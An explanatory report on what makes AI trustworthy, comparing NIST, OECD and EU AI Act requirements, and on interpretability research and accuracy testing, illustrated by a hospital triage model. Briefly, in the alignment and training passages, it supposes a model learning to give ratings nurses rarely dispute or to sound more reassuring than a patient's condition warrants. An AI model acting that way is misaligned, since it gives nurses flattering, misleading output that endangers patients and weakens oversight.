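# Requirements for interpretable, transparent and trustworthy AI, and whether large neural networks can meet them

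## What is asked of trustworthy AI, and why are large neural networks a hard case?

Governments, standards bodies and researchers call an AI system trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it. They usually require some mixture of accuracy, safety, robustness, interpretability, transparency and, more recently, alignment with human intentions. The term "trustworthy AI" entered official use around 2019, when a European Commission expert group published guidelines under that name, parts of which have since become law in the European Union. Most AI systems now in wide use are large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by an automatic procedure. Several of the requirements are hard to check because nobody chose each number for a reason.

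### Six requirements, one system

A hospital's emergency department might use a language model to help with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A patient or nurse would type in the symptoms, and the model would ask some questions and return an urgency level from one (see at once) to five, with a sentence of justification. A nurse would read the result and could overrule it. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes emergency patient triage.

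Accuracy is the most familiar demand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote one of the most widely used frameworks for AI risk. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) borrows an international standard's definition of accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values or "the values accepted as being true". Triage has to rely on accepted values, because no instrument measures a patient's true urgency. The hospital has to choose a stand-in, perhaps the judgement of senior nurses or what happened to the patient over the next day, and a model can do well against one and badly against the other. A single accuracy percentage also counts mistaking a heart attack for indigestion the same as mistaking indigestion for a heart attack. NIST therefore asks for false positive and false negative rates, measured on test cases that resemble real use.

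Under the same framework, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose the model rates 98% of patients correctly, but most of those it gets wrong are infants with blood poisoning. A less accurate model that tends to overestimate urgency might do less harm, if the department can handle the extra alarms. Safety therefore depends on the whole arrangement, including the nurse and what the department does when the model goes offline.

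Robustness means maintaining performance when circumstances change. Patients may misspell words or write in a second language, and a new disease may appear that was not in the training data. A patient might also deliberately use a phrase they have learned reliably produces a level one. NIST adds that a system should still limit harm in unexpected settings.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how the model arrives at its outputs. If the model rates a patient "level four" but the patient looks very ill, the nurse needs to know whether it detected something she missed or overlooked the signs she can see. The sentence of justification helps her only if it describes what produced the rating.

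Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its developers, users or society intend. The hospital wants the sickest patients seen first, but the model may have learned to give ratings that nurses rarely dispute. Both goals lead to the same ratings on most days but not on a bad day, so ordinary accuracy figures may not show which one the model has learned.

The hospital wants all of this together to make the system trustworthy. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), written at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, starts from the everyday sense of "trustworthy", which is "able to be relied upon as honest, responsible and truthful". Trustworthiness is a property of the system, whereas trust is an attitude of the people who use it, and a nurse can trust the system too much or too little.

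### The official lists

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: safety; validity and reliability; security and resilience; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; accountability and transparency; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. The European Commission's expert group also listed seven in 2019: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; environmental and societal well-being; and accountability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists five: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

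Levene and colleagues compared these lists and found broad agreement, but warned that similar words can have different meanings. They contrast NIST's fairness item with the requirement in a 2020 US executive order that AI be "lawful and respectful of our nation's values". The table below shows where each requirement from the triage example appears. It also covers transparency and includes the AI Act for comparison.

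| Requirement | NIST | EU expert group | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Valid and reliable | Part of technical robustness and safety | No heading | Article 15 |
| Robustness | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Article 15 |
| Safety | Safe | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Articles 9 and 14 |
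| Interpretability | Explainable and interpretable | Part of transparency | Transparency and explainability | Articles 13 and 86, in part |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Article 13 |
| Alignment | No heading | No heading; nearest is human agency and oversight | No heading; nearest is human-centred values | No heading; nearest is Article 14 |

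Only the AI Act is legally binding. The expert group wrote ethical guidelines, and the OECD's principles are a recommendation to governments. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), classes the American framework as voluntary. NIST is rewriting that framework. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House told the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This instruction could affect the wording on fairness, but it gives no obvious reason to alter the parts on accuracy, robustness or explanation.

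### What EU law demands, and from when

The AI Act applies directly in every member state, and violations can lead to fines. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems. It divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. In this case the deployer is the hospital.

Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 13*, the provider must make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions for use must state the system's tested accuracy and any known circumstances that might lower it. Information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable". The article does not require a model whose inner workings people can follow. On a plain reading, the provider of an opaque model (one whose outputs people can observe, but not the reasons for them)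 could therefore comply with good documentation.

*Article 14* concerns human oversight. The nurse must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. She must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no figure. The Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

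*Article 86* lets people such as the patient ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly and, in their view, adversely affects them. How much this gives a patient is debatable. "The software rated you level four and the nurse agreed" describes the system's role but doesn't explain why the software chose four. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), argues that the explanation has to be good enough for people to challenge the decision. With an opaque model, that is much harder than describing the system's role.

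Articles 13 to 15 were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including triage, from 2 August 2026. In the summer of 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety legislation. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Lawmakers had set the requirements before there was agreement on how to show that a system met them, and one reason they gave for the delay was that the technical standards explaining how to comply in practice were late.

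Article 86 is not among the postponed sections, and it applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a patient could invoke the right today. Two other duties are already in force. Providers of general-purpose models, which a triage tool might use, have had obligations since August 2025, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Since August 2026, according to the European Commission, providers must also design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI.

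### Why alignment is missing

None of the frameworks that Levene and colleagues compare has a heading for alignment, although the term was available and they cite a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel with "alignment" in its title. This is probably because of the kind of system the drafters had in mind. NIST's first characteristic rests on validation, meaning objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use". For a model that only scores loan applications, this covers most of what a separate demand for alignment would add, because somebody has specified the task and the model performs it well or badly. A general language model has no single intended use, and its training can give it tendencies that nobody specified. It therefore makes sense to ask what the system is pursuing, separately from how well it does a given job.

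The lists are also addressed to organisations. They attribute intentions to people and make people responsible for catching unwanted acts by the system, so the items closest to alignment are those about human oversight. A stop button helps against a misaligned system only if somebody notices the misalignment in time.

### Facts about the system and facts about what people know

Accuracy, robustness, safety and alignment concern what the system does or would do. The triage model will have some error rate on next month's patients whether or not anyone measures it. Interpretability and transparency depend on what people can find out about the system, which varies from person to person. An engineer at the company may understand a model that baffles the nurse, and a document kept in the company's files doesn't make the model transparent to the hospital. Levene and colleagues report that measures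 of accuracy are well established, but that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure interpretability or explainability, partly because so much depends on who receives the explanation.

Alignment is the hardest to place in this division. A system's behaviour gives some evidence of it, but the behaviour that matters most may occur in situations nobody has tried, so people will also want evidence about the system's inner workings.

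A trustworthy AI system must have qualities such as accuracy and safety, and people must be able to tell that it has them. A model could be accurate, robust, safe and aligned by luck, but a hospital that didn't know this would have no grounds for using it. Openness alone is not enough either, because a fully documented model can still be a bad one. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system has these qualities, and harder still as the system changes.

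NIST also holds that the characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, accuracy can be in tension with robustness, and an organisation may have to choose between predictive accuracy and interpretability (how often it must is disputed). In NIST's view, analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. NIST also maintains that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". That is a little hard to reconcile with accepting trade-offs, because if the weakest part sets the limit, a hospital that gives up interpretability for two more points of accuracy may end up with a less trustworthy system than it began with. NIST's further remark that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting resolves this difficulty. Even so, the framework lists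 "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" among the undesirable ones, and many people would put large neural networks in that class.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a very long piece of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number, and applies a simple rule to the total. In symbols, a neuron with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ computes

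*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Here the *w*'s and *b* are parameters, the numbers learned during training. The rule *f* is fixed in advance; a common choice replaces any negative total with zero. The result *a* is the neuron's activation. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and *b* = 1, the total is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the activation is 0. Changing the inputs can change the activation, but it doesn't change the parameters.

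Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Dozens of layers transform those lists, and a mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one token use information from earlier ones. The final layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, which is how the triage model produces the token "4" when it rates a patient at level four.

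Training begins from random parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. The training program computes a penalty, the loss, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If *p* was 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and if it was 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. Calculus then shows, for every parameter at once, which direction of change would lower the loss, and the program moves each parameter a small step that way:

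new parameter = old parameter − step size × (rate at which the loss rises with that parameter)

Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that continues text well. The model will continue quack medical advice as easily as sound advice, because its training text contains both.

Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which a nurse asks the right questions. They also use reinforcement learning, either after fine-tuning or alongside it. The model writes answers, and a human rater, an automatic check or a second model trained to imitate human raters scores each one. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The worry about alignment starts here, because this process reinforces whatever earns a high score. If raters like a reassuring tone,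 the triage model may become more reassuring than a patient's condition warrants.

### Why having the parameters is not enough

In ordinary software, an error points to a bug. Levene and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts numbers into ascending order. Only one result is correct, so any other means the code contains a mistake. People judge a learned model by how often its decisions are correct, and a wrong decision need not come from a mistake in any particular place.

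Hand-written programs and neural networks also differ in whether people can find the reasons for a rating. A programmer might write a triage rule that assigns level two to any patient whose blood oxygen is below 92 per cent. Anyone who wonders about a rating can find that line, and the programmer can defend it. The network contains no such line. A hospital with every parameter on its own computers could repeat every multiplication for the patient's case and arrive at the same "4". It would then have a complete record of what caused the rating, but it still could not tell the nurse whether the patient's chest pain affected it.

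Large neural networks are hard to explain partly because of their size, but a long calculation can often be explained briefly, so size is not the only reason. Training rewards good predictions. It doesn't label the network's numbers or push the network to store each idea in one place. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept such as "chest pain" may be spread across many neurons. Researchers can now recover parts of this structure, with effort. Asking the model for its reasons is not enough, because its answer comes from the same token-by-token process as the rating and may or may not describe that process correctly.

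Secrecy and opacity are therefore different problems. A company can remove the secrecy by publishing its model's parameters, training data and test results, but the model can remain as hard to interpret as before.

### Audits and access

An audit is a structured examination of a system against a stated question or standard, by its developer or by outsiders. What auditors can learn depends heavily on their access to the system. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. They could give the triage model thousands of invented patients, compare its ratings with those of experienced nurses, and then change one detail at a time. Levene and colleagues describe this kind of comparison for loans, where two applicants who differ only in gender should get the same answer. In triage, auditors would have to choose the detail carefully, since age and sex can properly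 affect urgency and a patient's surname should not. With this method, auditors see only how the model handles the cases they thought to try.

White-box access also lets auditors inspect a network's parameters and activations. They can record activations while the network rates a patient, or alter some and see whether the rating changes. This lets them investigate questions that outputs alone may not answer, such as whether the model represents a patient's ethnicity internally when nobody has mentioned it. To do this, they need methods that turn activations into something people can understand.

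A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually has black-box access, while the developer has full access. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office can order operators to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" and can appoint independent auditors. The quoted wording does not specify how deep the access must go. These powers apply only to systems the AI Office supervises, chiefly those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying general-purpose model. If a medical software firm built a triage tool on another company's model, national authorities would normally supervise the tool.

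## What makes a model interpretable, and does it cost accuracy?

Auditors who can inspect a network's activations still have to work out what the numbers mean. Developers could spare them some of that work by designing a model that people can follow. Whether such a model is less accurate, as many people expect, depends on the data and on what they mean by "interpretable".

### Several things called interpretability

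In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that people can state. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. A weighted sum of 5,000 named laboratory measurements is decomposable, and statisticians understand how to fit it, but it is not simulatable because nobody could work through it at a bedside.

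Lipton contrasts all of these with post-hoc explanations, which people extract from a model after training. A post-hoc explanation might be a sentence of justification, a heat map of the parts of an X-ray that most affected the output, or a list of similar past cases. It can be useful without showing how the model works. Human decisions are interpretable only in this way. A doctor's colleagues learn something from the reasons she gives, even though nobody can trace her decision through her neurons.

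A decision tree with 10,000 nodes shows how much these senses can differ. In a decision tree, a case goes through a series of yes-or-no questions, each answer determining the next question, until it reaches an endpoint (a leaf) with a verdict. A tree of this size has about 5,000 leaves, but if it is well balanced, each patient's case goes through only 12 or 13 questions, and a nurse could retrace any one rating by hand in a minute. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may need two versions, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction. The nurse could not keep the whole tree in mind or notice if one of the 5,000 leaves sent feverish infants to the back of the queue. A program could search the leaves for such errors, but a similar search is much harder with a neural network.

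The tree is decomposable in principle, since a question like "is the patient over 60?" has a plain meaning. But the significance of a fifth question about age, deep in one branch, depends on everything above it. Lipton gives a similar warning about simple weighted sums. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. The usual method for training a tree adds whichever question helps most at each step, which is easy to understand but doesn't guarantee the best tree overall. Lipton concludes that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore caps the depth of its decision trees before counting them as simulatable.

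In NIST's terms, transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability answers "why", including what the output means to the user. In ordinary use, "interpretability" covers both the how and the why. For the big tree, a log of inputs and ratings shows the nurse what happened, and the path of 12 questions shows her how the tree reached its rating. She may still not know why, because a path through "temperature below 38.2" and "arrived after 4 p.m." doesn't show what those facts have to do with urgency.

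None of this settles whether an explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three ways to find out:

- In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. Researchers could see whether nurses catch more wrong ratings with the explanation than without it, and compare that with the help they get from a colleague's explanation.
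- In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task. They might see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- In functionally-grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. Researchers use a measurable stand-in such as the number of nodes, ideally one that earlier experiments with people have validated.

The 10,000-node tree counts as interpretable if the proxy is path length, but not if it is the number of nodes. People could predict its output almost perfectly by following the questions, but they would find it harder to say what would have moved a patient from level four to level two, because they would have to search the neighbouring branches. The hospital cares most about whether nurses catch mistakes, and only the expensive experiment with nurses measures that directly.

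### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known argument for using models that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model, for her, is one whose form the designer has restricted so that people in that field can use it, for instance by allowing only a few rules. The argument runs as follows:

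1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that imitates the first.
2. If the imitation always gave the same output, people could use it and throw the black box away.
3. If it sometimes gives a different output, people cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the black box either.
4. For high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, researchers can usually build an interpretable model that is just as accurate.
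5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

In support of the third step, Rudin points out that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. The harm from this is limited, because a hospital with both models could run them side by side and see which patients they disagree on. She also raises a worse problem: two models can give the same output for different reasons. In American crime data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation that used race could match the predictions of a model that never used it. A defendant who relied on the imitation would then be misled about the reasons for his rating. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict re-offending. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's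 scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

The second step works for an imitation of the whole model, but many explanations cover only one decision and could not replace the model. An incomplete explanation can still be useful. In Lipton's example, a diagnostic model points to similar past cases, and a doctor can judge whether the resemblance matters. But a list of similar patients won't show the hospital whether a patient's surname affected a rating.

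The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. If no interpretable model were as accurate, the faults of explanations would justify caution with black boxes, but not yet a switch. Rudin proposes forbidding the use of a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require sellers to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter form of her proposal, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify.

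### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main exhibit is a model that fits on an index card. It predicts whether police will arrest a person again within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
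- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A woman of 22 with two prior offences meets the second rule, so the model predicts arrest. A man of 30 with the same record meets none of the rules, so it predicts no arrest. Anyone can also see what the model leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves that out too, but she suspects that many judges don't know this.

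An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.005, a rule earns its place only by correcting at least five cases in every thousand. CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most candidates without trying them, and in under a minute it could show that no other list built from the same conditions did better.

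*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares such lists with COMPAS on ten splits of the data. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, a gap much smaller than the variation of about 1.8 points between splits. COMPAS also has a practical disadvantage because it uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

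Both models are wrong about a third of the time, and both wrongly predict arrest much more often for black people than for white people. Readable rules don't remove that disparity, but they let people argue about the rule that causes it.

Beating COMPAS is also weak evidence about how interpretable models compare with complex machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could interpret it if the company published it. She reports more direct evidence from a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, where interpretable models did as well as black boxes with explanations attached. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came when engineers read the simple models, spotted errors in the data and corrected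 them, so an interpretable model can end up more accurate.

Lipton describes a medical case where a readable model would help in the same way. A system for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The data showed this because hospitals had been treating those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model for triage, patients with asthma would get less care and the prediction would stop being true. A doctor reading the model as a short list of rules would probably notice the asthma rule and question it.

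### Why a simple, accurate model often exists

Rudin explains these results with an idea that the statistician Leo Breiman named after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Let *F* be the class of models under consideration, *L*(*f*) the loss of a model *f* (for instance, the share of cases it gets wrong), and *f*\* the best model in the class. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is

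*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε }

If the best model is wrong 33% of the time and ε, the extra error allowed, is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 34% of the time. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures the set's size with the Rashomon ratio, the volume of the set divided by the volume of the whole class.

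A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose a class contains a million models, and a thousand of them are simple enough to print on a card. If 1% of all the models are in the Rashomon set, and simple models are as likely to be in it as any others, then about ten simple models should be accurate. The chance that no simple model is accurate would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If only one model in a million is in the set, the expected number of accurate simple models falls to 0.001.

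The argument depends on simple models having a fair chance of being good. Rudin thinks they often do because many outcomes are noisy. Of two people with the same age and criminal record, one may be re-arrested and the other not, so no model can predict re-arrest very well, and extra complexity can improve the predictions only a little. She told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that this holds for loan decisions, criminal risk and many problems in healthcare. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) compares classes of decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and reports that the Rashomon ratio was larger for the simpler classes. A researcher who expects some noise therefore has reason to try simple models first, even without knowing how much noise there is.

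### Images and text

Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of arrests. Single pixels and letters don't have meanings like these, so a short rule about them would be useless. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in image recognition, but argues that some interpretability is possible there too. Her group added a layer to image networks that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network adds up how closely the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. The final sum is readable, but the network still uses many opaque layers to calculate the resemblances.

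Interpretable models are even harder to build for language. Large networks probably have enormous Rashomon sets, but every member may be complicated, because conversation requires far more than a few rules. Text also contains a great deal of learnable structure, so larger models continue to learn more of it. For triage, a hospital might do well with a points system based on age, pulse and blood oxygen. But if patients describe their symptoms in their own words, the system must first interpret the text. A language model could do this and leave the rating to simple rules, but its interpretation of what the patient said would still be opaque.

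Some people go further and believe that good neural networks must be uninterpretable. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. That is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by making networks interpretable. Several groups have measured this loss by training language models under constraints meant to make them easier to interpret.

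### Language models built to be read

The strictest attempt came from OpenAI, where Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which a person could hope to trace.

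The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, and for each task looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it alone. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text.

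Understanding a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. This happened when they tested it, and long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

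Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while ordinary language models have billions. They spent about a day's work on each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they expect sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes both the size limit and the computing requirements as unsolved problems.

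Follow-up work applies decomposability to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation of its role in one circuit may not apply to the others.

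A milder constraint requires a smaller trade-off. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active, without constraining the weights. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in the main processing block of each layer, and only eight may be active at each token. To measure interpretability, they had another language model describe what activates a neuron, then use only that description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for chance. The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons in those blocks.

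Korznikov and colleagues also trained 35 versions and fitted a formula to the results:

loss ≈ 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

Here *M* measures the width of the blocks and *K* is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss slightly, and making the blocks about 2.3 times wider brings it back down. This trade-off looks acceptable, but the formula comes from very small models that write very simple stories. The main score is also functionally-grounded, meaning that a machine judged the neurons, although the researchers inspected 20 random neurons and found a recognisable concept in each.

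The largest of these models is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, which has eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. They then inserted a layer of concepts just before the model's output. For each token the model might produce, the score is an exact sum:

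score = contributions of named concepts + contributions of features without labels + remainder

At most 32 named concepts and 128 unlabelled features can contribute at once. A user can see which ones raised a token's score, then turn one up or down and watch the output change. Two training runs can produce equally good networks that work differently inside, but because the concepts are fixed in advance, the outputs of both would at least be expressed in terms of the same named concepts.

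To isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased, while their measures of interpretability improved. They also compared the full model with other open models of about the same size. The table shows average benchmark scores in per cent. The average for the other models is calculated from the paper's figures.

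| Version | Steerling-8B | Lowest other model | Average of other models | Highest other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.6 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 67.3 |
| Tuned to follow instructions | 33.6 | 27.9 | 45.4 | 55.4 |

The base model is about 11% below the average, and the tuned version, which is closer to what a hospital would use, is about 26% below. Some of that gap is due to the other models being trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, not to interpretability. Tuning also made the named concepts overlap more with the unlabelled features, which makes explanations based on the named concepts less clear-cut.

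Interpretability carries a small penalty in Steerling-8B partly because the model explains less than the sparse models do. If it rated a patient at level four, a nurse could see that the concept "indigestion" had pushed the score towards "4". She could not see why the patient's complaint of chest pain had led to "indigestion", because that step happens in the billions of ordinary parameters below the concept layer. To find out, researchers would need the same methods they use on any other large network.

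## What can testing show about accuracy and robustness?

A hospital, for example, can measure how often a model is wrong without reading its parameters, using black-box access and a set of cases whose right answers people have agreed on. How useful that measurement is depends on where the cases came from, how many there were, and whether anyone will later try to make the model fail.

### What an accuracy figure means

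Suppose the hospital picks 500 of last year's patients at random and asks senior nurses to agree on the right urgency level for each. The triage model matches them on 450, so its measured accuracy is 90%. Another random 500 would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error describes how much such figures vary:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/500) ≈ 0.013

Here *p* is the measured accuracy and *n* is the number of cases. The model's accuracy over all of last year's patients is probably within about two standard errors of the measured figure, which is between 87% and 93%.

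The formula assumes the cases are independent. But a test set might contain 50 patient stories, each told in ten ways, and a model that misreads one version of a story will often misread the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per story and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 500 cases are equivalent to about 263 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on two popular benchmarks.

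Many developers leave out error bars. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This affects rankings. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for such calculations, reanalysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

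Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on some groups, so NIST suggests breaking results down by segments of the data. If 20 of the 500 patients were infants and the model rated 16 of them correctly, its accuracy for infants was 80%. With so few cases, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. To find out whether the model is worse with infants, the hospital would have to test it on many more of them.

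Some models give a confidence level with each answer. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the ratings it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. But a calibrated model may not help the nurse decide which ratings to check. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives her the same number for every rating. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a correct attempt has a higher confidence than a failed one.

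### Why a high score may not carry over to use

Test questions often end up in training data because researchers publish benchmarks on the internet, where developers collect text. A model can then score well because it has already seen the answers, a problem known as contamination. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

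A benchmark can keep its questions secret and still test the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues cite a mathematics exam that bans calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger ones. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics (2026) separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

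A model's good test score can depend on the format of the test data, as a recent study of electricity grid models shows. Grid operators have to decide how much each power station should produce, and trained networks can approximate that calculation quickly. Developers usually test these networks on grids written in one format. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, rewrote the same grids in 13 ways that should not change the answer, such as listing the parts in a different order. One of the two trained models they tested gave consistent answers on only one of the 13 checks, and the other on four. Their tolerance was strict, but every set-up still failed at least four checks when they loosened it a thousandfold in a wider screen that included untrained networks. They traced part of the inconsistency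 in one trained model to an indexing bug, which they would not have found by measuring accuracy in the usual format.

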